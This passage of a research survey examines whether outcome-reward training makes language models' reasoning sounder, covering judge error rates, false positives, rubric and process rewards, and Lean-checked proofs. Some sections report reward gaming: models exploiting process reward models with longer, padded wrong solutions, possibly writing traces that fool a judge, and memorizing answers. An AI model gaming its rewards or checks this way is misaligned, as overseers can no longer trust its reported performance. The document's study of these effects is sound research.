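Researchers can study how training changes reasoning by grading traces from several points in the same training run. A run produces far too many traces for people to read, so these studies mostly rely on LLM judges, and any mistakes the judges make carry over into the results.

### How well LLM judges detect flaws

In their study of repeated sampling, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-Math 72B to find the false positives among 453 solutions that people had already marked. All three did badly. The prompt asked for only "True" or "False", which left the models little room to work through a solution before answering.

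Mang and colleagues had much better results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer reasoning model. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.90 against human labels. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged solutions that really are flawed, with recall, the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect judge scores 1. In a separate comparison of smaller models, a process reward model scored about 0.38, and Qwen3-4B with a list of flaw types in its prompt scored about 0.55. A 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained to apply a marking scheme for each problem scored 0.69.

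Gemini's score may be slightly inflated. The annotators built the team's taxonomy of flaws from categories that Gemini had drafted, and they could consult large models as they worked. If the team tested Gemini against these annotators' labels, the labels were not fully independent of Gemini. A good score in mathematics also may not carry over to other subjects. In the physics study, eight judges flagged only about half of the flawed solutions that had correct answers.

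A judge that is itself a language model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, because outcome training can leave its reasoning unchecked. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that supply rewards for training other models, rather than judges that check mathematical steps. They measured rationale consistency, which is how closely a judge's reasons match human ones. When they trained a judge only to give correct verdicts, its rationale consistency declined. Rewarding the reasons as well reversed the decline.

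### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose that 10% of a model's correct-answer solutions are flawed. A judge catches 80% of the flawed ones but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 solutions:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a false positive rate of 17% instead of 10%, and more than half of the solutions it flags are sound. Anyone who knows how often the judge catches real flaws (its catch rate) and how often it flags sound solutions (its false alarm rate) can undo the error:

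true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10.

An F1 score is not enough for this correction, because it depends on how common flaws are. On a set where 38% of solutions are flawed, a judge with precision and recall of 0.90 flags about 6% of the sound solutions, but it flags 38% of solutions overall, which matches the true rate. On a set where only 10% are flawed, the same judge flags about 14.5% of solutions, and its F1 score drops to about 0.73.

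Comparing two points in training removes part of the problem. With the judge in the table, a real fall from 50% to 30% would appear as a fall from 45% to 31%, which is in the right direction but too small.

But the comparison works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the true rate stays at 50% but the flaws become harder to spot, so the catch rate drops from 80% to 52%. The reported rate again falls from 45% to 31%, even though the reasoning is no better.

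### Sounder traces in a 32-billion-parameter model

Wen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that reasoning becomes sounder during training. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model before any RLVR, with DAPO-Qwen-32B. Other researchers had trained the base model into DAPO-Qwen-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO.

The judge was an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that read each trace three times. The team reported results under three rules, which count a trace as sound if it passes any, most or all of the readings. If the judge's errors were independent, a judge that misses 20% of flaws per reading would miss the same flaw all three times in only 0.8% of cases. However, the judge may make the same error on every reading. Requiring three passes also rejects more sound traces. If the judge wrongly rejects 10%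 of them per reading, it would reject 27% over three independent readings.

The team's main measure is CoT-Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K solutions has both a correct answer and a trace that the judge accepts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 correct answers, only one of them with a sound trace. If we draw 4 of the 16 attempts at random, the two measures are:

- Pass@4 = 1 − 495/1,820 = 73%
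- CoT-Pass@4 = 1 − 1,365/1,820 = 25%

In each fraction, the denominator, 1,820, is the number of ways to choose 4 attempts from 16. The numerator is the number of those choices that contain no success.

On Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. Other researchers had taken this as a sign that RLVR only helps a model find answers it could already reach. But on CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

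The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could already produce sound solutions with enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva Math, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, unlike the problems used in training.

The team read some of the base model's solutions that the judge had rejected and agreed with the judge's objections. In one problem, a rhombus ABCD has its corners on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1, and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square with diagonal a, put the point (a/2, a/2) on the hyperbola, and got a² = 480, which is the correct answer. But a corner of such a square would be at (a/√8, a/√8), which gives a² = 960. The misplaced point happened to cancel the error of assuming a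 square.

These checks covered rejected traces, so they do not show how often the judge accepted a flawed one. This matters at large K because a single wrongly accepted trace can make a question count as solved. Such mistakes would probably help the base model more, since more of its correct answers seem to be guesses. They could explain the trained model's lead only if that model's flaws were harder to detect.

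### When the improvement happened

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training, which took over two weeks on 32 processors. Their model scored about 44% on AIME 2024, compared with over 50% for the original. For each training question, they tracked the share of correct answers whose traces the judge accepted, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. Tracking each question separately keeps changes in difficulty from distorting the trend.

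The share rose early in training, and its average kept rising throughout the run. This happened both on questions the base model had answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts and on harder ones. CoT-Pass@1 on AIME 2024 also improved within the first 20 steps, so the gains were not limited to the training questions.

After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly on nearly every attempt. On half of those questions, the judge still found flaws in about 30% or more of the correct solutions. Because nearly all answers to these questions were already correct, the outcome reward could do little to remove the flaws.

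The true figure may differ from that 30%, depending on the judge's error rates, which the team does not give. If the judge caught 80% of flawed reasoning and wrongly flagged 10% of sound reasoning, the true figure would be about 29%. If it caught the same share but wrongly flagged 25%, the true figure would be about 9%. A high false alarm rate is plausible because the team prompted the judge to look for missing steps and incomplete justifications as well as outright errors.

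Wen and colleagues mention that the rise could also mean the model learned to write traces in which this particular judge finds no errors. The judge's verdicts were not part of the reward, so training did not directly favour traces that fool the judge, but it could still have made flaws harder to spot as a side effect.

### Using the traces to teach another model

The team also tested the quality of the traces without a judge. They collected traces for the same training questions from the base model, steps 0–20, steps 180–200 and the finished DAPO model. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train fresh copies of the base model to imitate each set. If later traces contain better reasoning, training on them should produce better models.

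Copies trained on traces from later stages of training scored steadily higher on AIME. The copy trained on the finished model's traces roughly matched that model's single-attempt accuracy and came close to it on CoT-Pass@K.

Traces that the judge had marked as flawed also became better teaching material as training went on. Wen and colleagues conclude that these traces had improved overall despite their errors. Many of the errors may also have been trivial or false alarms.

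This experiment mainly measures how useful the traces are for getting correct answers, rather than how sound they are. Small models trained on the mismatched traces that Puduppully and colleagues used, for instance, learned to give mostly correct answers without any valid reasoning. The later DAPO traces may be sounder, but they could also teach useful habits such as trying several approaches.

The improvement in CoT-Pass@K did not appear in every model. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B started from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. RLVR improved its single-attempt results, but at large K it did not clearly outperform the starting model, even on CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that the starting model had already learned through imitation most of what an answer reward could add in mathematics.

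### Questions on which reasoning stays poor

An average over many questions can hide those on which the model doesn't improve. Chen and colleagues studied questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% of the time before training. The model improved steadily on some of them, but on others it still succeeded less than 10% of the time at the end, despite earning occasional rewards. They call these questions "unlearnable", although a question that is unlearnable for one model may be easy for another.

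| Model | Training problems | Learned | Rewarded but not learned | Never rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | MATH, levels 1–4 | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH, levels 3–5 | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 problems | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

These are shares of the initially difficult questions. The team trained each model three times and put a question in the first or second group only if all three runs agreed, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

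GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind the smallest model's correct answers from 0 to 5, using 100 questions from each group. Before training, the reasoning was best on easy questions and worst on unlearnable ones. Early in training, it improved substantially on learnable questions but stayed poor on many unlearnable ones, so the gap between the two groups widened. The team's example of this poor reasoning is the trace that found a volume of 32 from a false square.

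One possible explanation is that correct answers to these questions are too rare to have much effect. To test this, the team made every question contribute exactly one correct and seven wrong rollouts to each update, reusing earlier correct rollouts where necessary. The model then improved more slowly on the learnable questions, but the gap remained. Training on unlearnable questions alone, with 64 rollouts per question, did not help much either.

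The small model also failed to learn these questions by imitating solutions with correct final answers from a model with 7 billion parameters. A shortage of good examples therefore can't easily explain the problem, although some of those solutions may have contained flawed reasoning because the team selected them by their final answers.

Chen and colleagues then compared the gradients for different questions. A gradient is the change to the network's parameters that would make a given rollout more likely. Correct rollouts for easy questions had very similar gradients, so learning one easy question should help with others. The gradients for unlearnable questions had little in common with those for other questions or with each other.

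This suggests that the reward reinforced tricks that work only once, such as multiplying by 1/8 for a "unit cell". Sound methods the model learned on other questions also failed to transfer. Even after the small model learned to solve subproblems that GPT-5 had created from the unlearnable questions, it made little progress on the original questions.

However, this result is less surprising given how the team defined the groups. A question counts as unlearnable only if correct answers to it stay rare, and rare correct answers are the most likely to be lucky, as the Minerva sample suggested. Poor reasoning may prevent learning, but a failure to learn also means that there are few sound solutions to score. When training continued longer, the reward on some of these questions rose sharply while accuracy on separate test problems fell, possibly because the model was memorizing the answers.

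### Local errors that earn rewards

Even a trace that reaches its answer by sound reasoning can contain errors that are rewarded along with the rest. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors during the first 50 GRPO updates of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to mark passages with local errors in rollouts that had earned a positive advantage. Their description of these errors includes wrong calculations, irrelevant detours and garbled text.

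The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint, so the errors persisted. Because these are counts rather than shares of all tokens, they do not show whether errors became more or less common. A solution with a local error isn't necessarily a false positive, because the model may correct the error or never use it.

The team built a simple artificial task, in which the best action at each step was known, to test whether rewarding such errors slows learning. Giving every step the same credit, as GRPO does, worked worse than giving each step its own reward. The gap was larger when attempts were longer, good actions were rarer or groups were smaller.

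A remedy called TACO reduces the credit for tokens that were surprisingly unlikely in context. If a hundred tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 1%, so whichever one the model chooses is unsurprising and keeps its full credit. But if the model gave another token a probability of 99%, choosing a 1% token looks more like a mistake, so TACO reduces its credit without removing it.

TACO achieved higher average accuracy than ordinary GRPO on eight benchmarks, with 31.8% versus 28.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 43.8% versus 40.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model. These scores measure the accuracy of answers, so they are only indirect evidence that the tokens with reduced credit were errors.

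### Traces that disagree with the answer

In tasks with images, a model's reasoning trace sometimes points to one answer while the model gives another. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen vision models using GRPO with rewards for format and correct answers. They then used GPT-5 to compare the trace's conclusion with the final answer in about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. These mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common.

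When the two disagreed, the final answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion. The outcome reward therefore reinforced some responses whose traces argued for a different answer. These are the inconsistency rates on test questions after training:

| Test | Qwen2-VL 2B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (visual perception) | 17.8% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 8.1% |
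| MathVision (mathematics) | 47.0% | 25.5% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 74.9% | 10.1% | 16.1% | 9.9% |
| PuzzleVQA (puzzles) | 100% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 16.3% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA (puzzles) | 96.6% | 31.5% | 16.5% | 12.5% |

GPT-5 counted a response as inconsistent if the trace contradicted the answer or did not state one. The smallest model answered 51% of those puzzles correctly, so its 100% inconsistency rate probably reflects empty or incomplete traces rather than traces that all contradicted the answer. A consistent trace can also be unsound, since a badly flawed argument can still lead to the answer the model gives.

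Cao and colleagues then added a reward for consistency, using a small classifier they had trained on GPT-5's labels. Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and test, and accuracy rose in 15. Inconsistency fell most for Qwen2-VL 7B on PuzzleVQA, from 30.2% to 5.0%. The reward did little for the smallest model's puzzle traces, perhaps because those traces had too little content to reward.

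### Changes inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the network's internal activity instead of its traces, using 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of its RLVR training. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy on single attempts rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of only three problems out of the 128 tested.

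The researchers planted an arithmetic mistake in an early step of a correct solution and had the model write the rest. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to distinguish altered solutions from unaltered ones. They measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the mistake was adding 3 to a number, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, a range small enough to be noise. Scores for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat.

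The same method could detect change at the final answer, where a probe used the model's activity to distinguish early versions from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The probe did little better than chance when it used activity at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than the experiment supports. A model might represent errors the same way as before but make fewer of them, and the study did not assess whether the reasoning traces were sound. It also did not include a version of the model from before step 200, so it could have missed an early change. The result comes from one small model on grade-school problems.

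### Average improvement and persistent flaws

Reasoning can improve on average while training continues to reward flawed solutions. Here is an invented example for 100 rollouts on the same questions:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 60% | 30% |
| Sound solutions with correct answers | 8 | 63 |
| Flawed solutions with correct answers | 12 | 27 |

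The false positive rate has halved, and sound solutions are almost eight times as common. But the number of flawed solutions that earn a reward has more than doubled. A count like the one by Lou and colleagues could therefore stay high while the false positive rate falls.

Training can reinforce flaws less even as it rewards more flawed solutions. If all the questions are equally difficult, each correct rollout has an advantage of 2 in the early stage and about 0.33 in the late stage, so the total positive advantage of the flawed solutions falls from 24 to 9. The reward also does less to remove flaws late in training, which fits the leftover flaws that Wen and colleagues found on questions their model had mastered.

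Question difficulty explains much of the apparent conflict between Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The improvement in the 32-billion-parameter model was measurable even on hard questions, but the remaining 30% comes from questions it had learned to answer almost every time. The smaller model's persistently poor reasoning comes from questions it never learned. Outcome rewards can make sound reasoning more common only where the model already produces some, as the theorem by Wen and colleagues implies.

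Model size probably matters too. The smallest vision model had the highest inconsistency rate on every test, and in Pham and colleagues' reading experiments, outcome training weakened support for the steps most clearly in the smallest model. But none of these studies compares a wide range of sizes on the same mathematics questions with the same judge. Chen and colleagues trained their two Qwen models on different problems, so size may not explain why the larger one had a smaller share of unlearnable questions.

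The results also depend on the type of task. Cao and colleagues found less inconsistency in perception tasks, where a model can often read the answer from the image, than in most multi-step mathematics and puzzle tasks. DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers, and its gains did not extend to the free-form answers in Minerva Math.

The judges also assessed different things. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic error, corrects it two lines later and finishes with a valid argument. The judge used by Wen and colleagues might reject the whole trace, while GPT-5-mini might give it 4 out of 5. Claude could mark a few tokens as a local error, and GPT-5 would rate the trace as consistent with the model's answer.

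People could check the trend by marking a random sample of traces from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint they came from. With 200 correct-answer traces per checkpoint, the margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points, which is enough to confirm a fall in the false positive rate from 50% to 30%. The same labels would show whether the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate changed during training.

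## Experiments that change what is rewarded or taught

Researchers train copies of the same model with different rewards, or on different example traces, and compare the results. This helps them separate the effect of the reward from everything else in training. Following a single model through training shows how its reasoning changes, but not which changes the reward caused.

### Rewarding answers or steps on school problems

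*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of outcome and process training on a natural-language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K.

For outcome training, the researchers prompted the model with five worked examples and had it attempt each training problem 96 times. They kept the attempts with a correct final answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. For process training, they trained the same base model to imitate solutions written by people.

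At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team selected one by majority vote or with a reward model. The reward models predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from labels that depend only on the final answer, so every step of a solution gets the same label. A process-supervised reward model learns from human judgements of whether the steps so far are correct.

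Annotators then looked for major mistakes in correct-answer solutions to 200 problems per model. The ranges in this table run from the rate when both raters had to report a mistake to the rate when one was enough:

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
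| Human solutions, then answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) |
| Answers only | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Human solutions | Outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human solutions | Process-supervised model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |

Training on answers alone gave almost the same accuracy as training on human solutions, but the model's reasoning contained many more flawed steps. The raters often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. Some of the flaws were closer to errors in English than in mathematics. For example, in one problem a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model correctly found six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get 12.

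The paper's summary reports that the false positive rate fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but these figures come from very different systems. The 14.0% is from earlier work on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model prompted with only a few worked examples. The 3.4% (range 0–6.8%) is for DeepMind's best system, which was first trained to imitate human solutions, then trained on its own solutions that an outcome-supervised reward model scored highest. The same kind of reward model also selected its final solutions. Changing the reward can therefore explain only part of the drop.

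The experiment also doesn't show whether outcome training made the model's reasoning worse, because annotators did not mark solutions from the prompted model the team started with.

### Why a reward model can learn about steps from answers

DeepMind's best system used no human judgements of individual steps. Its outcome-supervised reward model had apparently learned to evaluate steps even though it was trained on answer labels. When this model also selected the training data for the system that had started from five worked examples, the false positive rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

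On a set of solutions with human step labels, the outcome-supervised reward model's predictions matched those labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels, the kind it had learned from, only 77% of the time. To predict whether an answer is correct, a reward model could solve the problem itself or check whether the steps look right. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking the steps is easier to learn.

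Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. If a solution goes wrong at step five, the answer label marks its first four steps as incorrect even though they are correct. A reward model that can't predict the mistake will rate those steps as correct, and so agree with the human labels. This can't be the full explanation, because the team found similar results when it looked only at the final step.

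This kind of learning works only if flawed steps usually lead to wrong answers. That is mostly true on GSM8K. On harder sets such as Omni-MATH, flawed steps often precede a correct answer, so a reward model trained on answer labels would learn to accept many of them. Uesato and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to other domains.

### A small model with longer, less valid traces

Process rewards do not always improve the reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K using GRPO. Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. These are the results:

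| Reward | Accuracy (1,319 questions) | Valid traces (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

The process reward improved accuracy, but fewer of the traces were valid. The paper's abstract states the opposite, that process-only training gave higher step validity. The difference between 40% and 22% is only about eight traces and could be due to chance, but the difference between 22% and 60% is less likely to be.

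The process-only model wrote much longer traces than the others, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in them. A reward for matching individual calculations does little to make the steps fit together. The process-only model also had the lowest share of matching steps on these 45 questions, even though that is what its reward measured.

### A marking scheme for each problem

Mang and colleagues designed a reward for the whole argument. They built it in three stages:

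1. **Rubric.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. Their sample rubric is for proving that a quadrilateral is a square. It gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A student who shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus. The rubrics had to accept any valid method.
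2. **Scoring model.** Gemini used the rubrics to score solutions of varying quality. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate Gemini's marking, then used reinforcement learning to bring its scores closer to Gemini's.
3. **Training run.** The team trained another copy of the same Qwen3 base model on about 9,000 problems, using the scoring model's mark as the reward. A baseline model had the same starting point, problems and settings, but an outcome reward.

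Suppose a rubric gives 2 points out of 10 to a lucky guess and 8 to a careful solution with a slip in its last line. The outcome rewards would be 1 and 0, while the rubric rewards would be 0.2 and 0.8.

The team's main measure was Verified Pass@K, which, like CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if a judge accepts the reasoning. The judge was again Gemini. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the baseline and 62.6% for the rubric-trained model, a difference of about 11 of the 30 problems. The gap between ordinary and verified Pass@1024 shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so ordinary Pass@1024 must also have risen, from about 58% to 84%.

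The mix of flaws changed as well:

| Flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues think that errors with no effect on the answer became more common because the rubric-trained model wrote longer, more detailed solutions. Their example is the problem about reflections and shifts in which the baseline had confused single moves with whole rounds. The rubric-trained model solved it with a valid proof, then made a much less serious error when it checked its answer by working through all six rounds, writing (7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

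These counts may exaggerate the improvement because they leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. The rubric-trained model had learned to earn high scores, so the counts probably leave out a larger share of its flawed solutions.

### What the human marks show

Annotators found flawed reasoning in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 correct answers (33%), compared with 38% of the baseline's. The rubric-trained model gave 304 correct answers with sound reasoning, compared with the baseline's 251, but almost the same number with flawed reasoning. The small difference in the false positive rate could be due to chance. It could also understate the improvement if the extra correct answers were on harder problems.

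This change is much smaller than the one in Verified Pass@1024, partly because Verified Pass@1024 measures whether a model can produce a sound solution at least once in 1,024 attempts. Among individual solutions from the rubric-trained model, about a third of those with correct answers still contain flawed reasoning.

Judged by the human marks, Gemini identified about 97% of the flawed solutions but also rejected about 17% of the sound ones. Its F1 score for recognizing sound solutions was 0.90. It wrongly rejected solutions at almost the same rate for both models, so it doesn't seem to have favoured the rubric-trained one.

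### The stronger teacher

For the rubric-trained model, Gemini wrote the rubrics and scored the examples used to train the scoring model, while the baseline's reward used only the answer key. The improvement could therefore come from the rubric format, Gemini's mathematical ability, or both.

Mang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that rubrics help because marking against explicit criteria is easier than judging a solution from scratch, and because people can inspect the criteria. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison in which Gemini scores solutions without rubrics. The team says this would cost too much, because scoring every step of ten solutions takes about 200 Gemini calls per problem, while writing a rubric takes one.

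An easier test seems possible. Gemini had already scored whole solutions to create the scoring model's training data. The team could have Gemini score the same solutions without a rubric, then train a second scoring model on those scores. If a model trained with the second scorer did as well as one trained with the first, the rubrics would add little.

### Step feedback alongside an answer check

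In VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues use ordinary GRPO unless every attempt at a question is wrong, in which case a process reward model scores the steps. Each step then gets credit for its own score and those of all later steps:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₙ

If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. VeriGate subtracts the average credit across all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation, so steps with above-average credit become more likely.

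This design does not directly address false positives. A flawed solution with a correct answer still gets its full advantage, and VeriGate makes no correction when every answer in a group is correct.

Compared with ordinary GRPO, VeriGate raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 27.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. For the larger model, going from two to three correct answers out of 30 on AIME counts as a gain of about 50%.

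The team measured reasoning quality with a second process reward model that was not used in training. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.14, compared with 0.03 for a model trained only on step scores. But the test did not include ordinary GRPO, and fewer than 2% of the answers were correct, so it provides almost no evidence about the reasoning behind correct answers.

*ContextRL* (2026), a method for models that accept images, uses a reward model to find correct answers with flawed reasoning, and withholds their reward. In one pass through the training data, it found about 20,600 such answers among 230,000 responses, which was roughly 15% of all correct answers. This leaves more questions with no rewarded response, so the method samples again on difficult questions.

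*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) measures soundness on logic tasks where a program can check the trace as well as the answer. With an outcome reward alone, performance on abductive tasks, which involve reasoning from observations back to causes, fell below its level before reinforcement learning. Giving a weight of 20% to matching a reference trace reversed the decline.

### Proofs that a computer can check

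In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned step scorer with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each question gives premises and a statement, and the model has to decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. The team first translated each question into Lean.

Before its answer, the model writes three sections: one on whether the premises prove the statement, one on whether they prove its negation, and one on whether they prove neither. Any claim that a proof exists must include the proof, written in Lean.

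The whole response earns a reward for a correct answer in the right format. Each section also earns rewards for reaching the right verdict and for agreeing with the final answer, and the first two sections can earn more for a proof that Lean accepts. Section rewards affect only the text of that section. If the model correctly answers "true" but its proof fails, it still gets the answer reward but not the rewards for a valid and consistent proof.

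These are the average accuracies of Qwen3-8B on six logic benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 90.0% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 92.7% |
| GRPO with section rewards added | 93.7% |
| Section rewards, plus proof repair during the test | 96.5% |

The section rewards added about one percentage point. Much of the full system's advantage came from letting the model use Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs during the test. The random rewards carried no information about correctness, yet they produced most of the gain seen with ordinary GRPO.

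The main results report only the accuracy of answers. The paper does not compare how many correct answers came with failed proofs under each reward, although Lean could have shown this. Lean does not check the explanation in ordinary language or whether the translated premises match the original question, so either could be wrong even when Lean accepts the proof.

### Training on traces that belong to other problems

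*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accurate answers require valid traces, which would make better accuracy good evidence of better reasoning. It used small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

The training traces recorded every operation of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A program could therefore check each trace the models wrote, and it rejected any that contained an illegal operation. The team trained some models on the correct traces and others on shuffled data, which paired each maze and a correct path with the trace from a different maze.

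On mazes without loops, a model trained only on paths solved 10.0%. A model trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on shuffled traces solved 83.3%, though none of the traces it wrote were valid. The gap was larger on mazes with randomly placed walls, where training on shuffled traces led to 89.1% accuracy and training on correct ones led to 56.2%.

The team then trained these models further with GRPO:

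| Mazes | Training traces | Solved | Valid traces among solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Without loops | Shuffled | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

In the third row, the false positive rate rose from 19% to 57%, and the share of all mazes solved with a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%. The higher false positive rate alone would not imply that fall, because accuracy also rose. On mazes without loops, the share solved with a valid trace rose from about 78% to 88%.

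The theorem by Wen and colleagues predicts that sound reasoning will become more common, but only if such reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. That condition may not hold for the mazes with random walls, because the model trained on shuffled traces solved most of them without any valid reasoning.

It isn't clear why irrelevant traces help. When the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the shuffled share grew. They conclude that consistent training traces matter more than correct ones. They also suggest that the trace may act as extra text that makes a correct answer more likely, regardless of what the trace means to a human reader.

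The content of a trace matters more in some other tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that, in multiplication and dynamic programming, reducing the traces to numbers and symbols had little effect. The models seem to use the trace to store intermediate results they need.

The maze models were small and had a vocabulary of only 944 symbols, so they may behave differently from models trained on ordinary language. However, the team reports broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same kinds of traces. So in at least some tasks, a model can be accurate without valid traces, and we can't conclude from the higher scores of VeriGate and VeriLogic alone that reasoning became sounder. Researchers have to measure soundness separately, or reward the trace for actually producing the answer.

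### The cost of marking steps

Human step labels are expensive even for school problems. Uesato and colleagues trained their process-supervised reward model on 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels, after discarding about 20% of the data because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems. An answer label takes one to four tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds.

Marking every solution in a large training run would cost far more. Mang and colleagues paid their annotators $27.50 an hour. At that rate, and assuming ten minutes per solution, marking the 5.3 million solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would cost about $24 million.

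A process reward model avoids most of that cost, but training it on cheaper labels can make it much worse. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares reward models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. A reward model trained on automatically generated labels did very poorly, while one trained with large-scale step annotation did best overall.

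Using a stronger language model to mark solutions avoids much of the human labour, but it limits training to problems that the marker can handle. Mang and colleagues dropped every problem on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the answer key. Their scoring model also stayed fixed during training, so it could give low scores to valid arguments unlike those it had learned from. Of the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were still false positives, and training on its scores does not penalise the flaws in those solutions.

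### How models exploit step rewards

A reward model can do more harm by approving a wrong step than by rejecting a correct one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that the wrong approval teaches the language model to repeat the step, while the wrong rejection mainly slows the search for a solution.

When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer reward with step scores, their smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary GRPO. In a related run on hard questions, the step scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers barely changed. Wrong solutions with high scores tended to be longer, have more steps and repeat certain stylistic words. The larger model lost little accuracy when step scores replaced the answer reward.

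VeriGate greatly reduced this problem, and the team proves that the model gains nothing by raising every step's credit by the same amount. But the proof does not cover adding steps. Suppose two wrong attempts have three and six steps, and every step scores 0.5. The average credit per step is 1.0 in the short attempt and 1.75 in the long one, so training would on balance favour the longer attempt even though its steps are no better.

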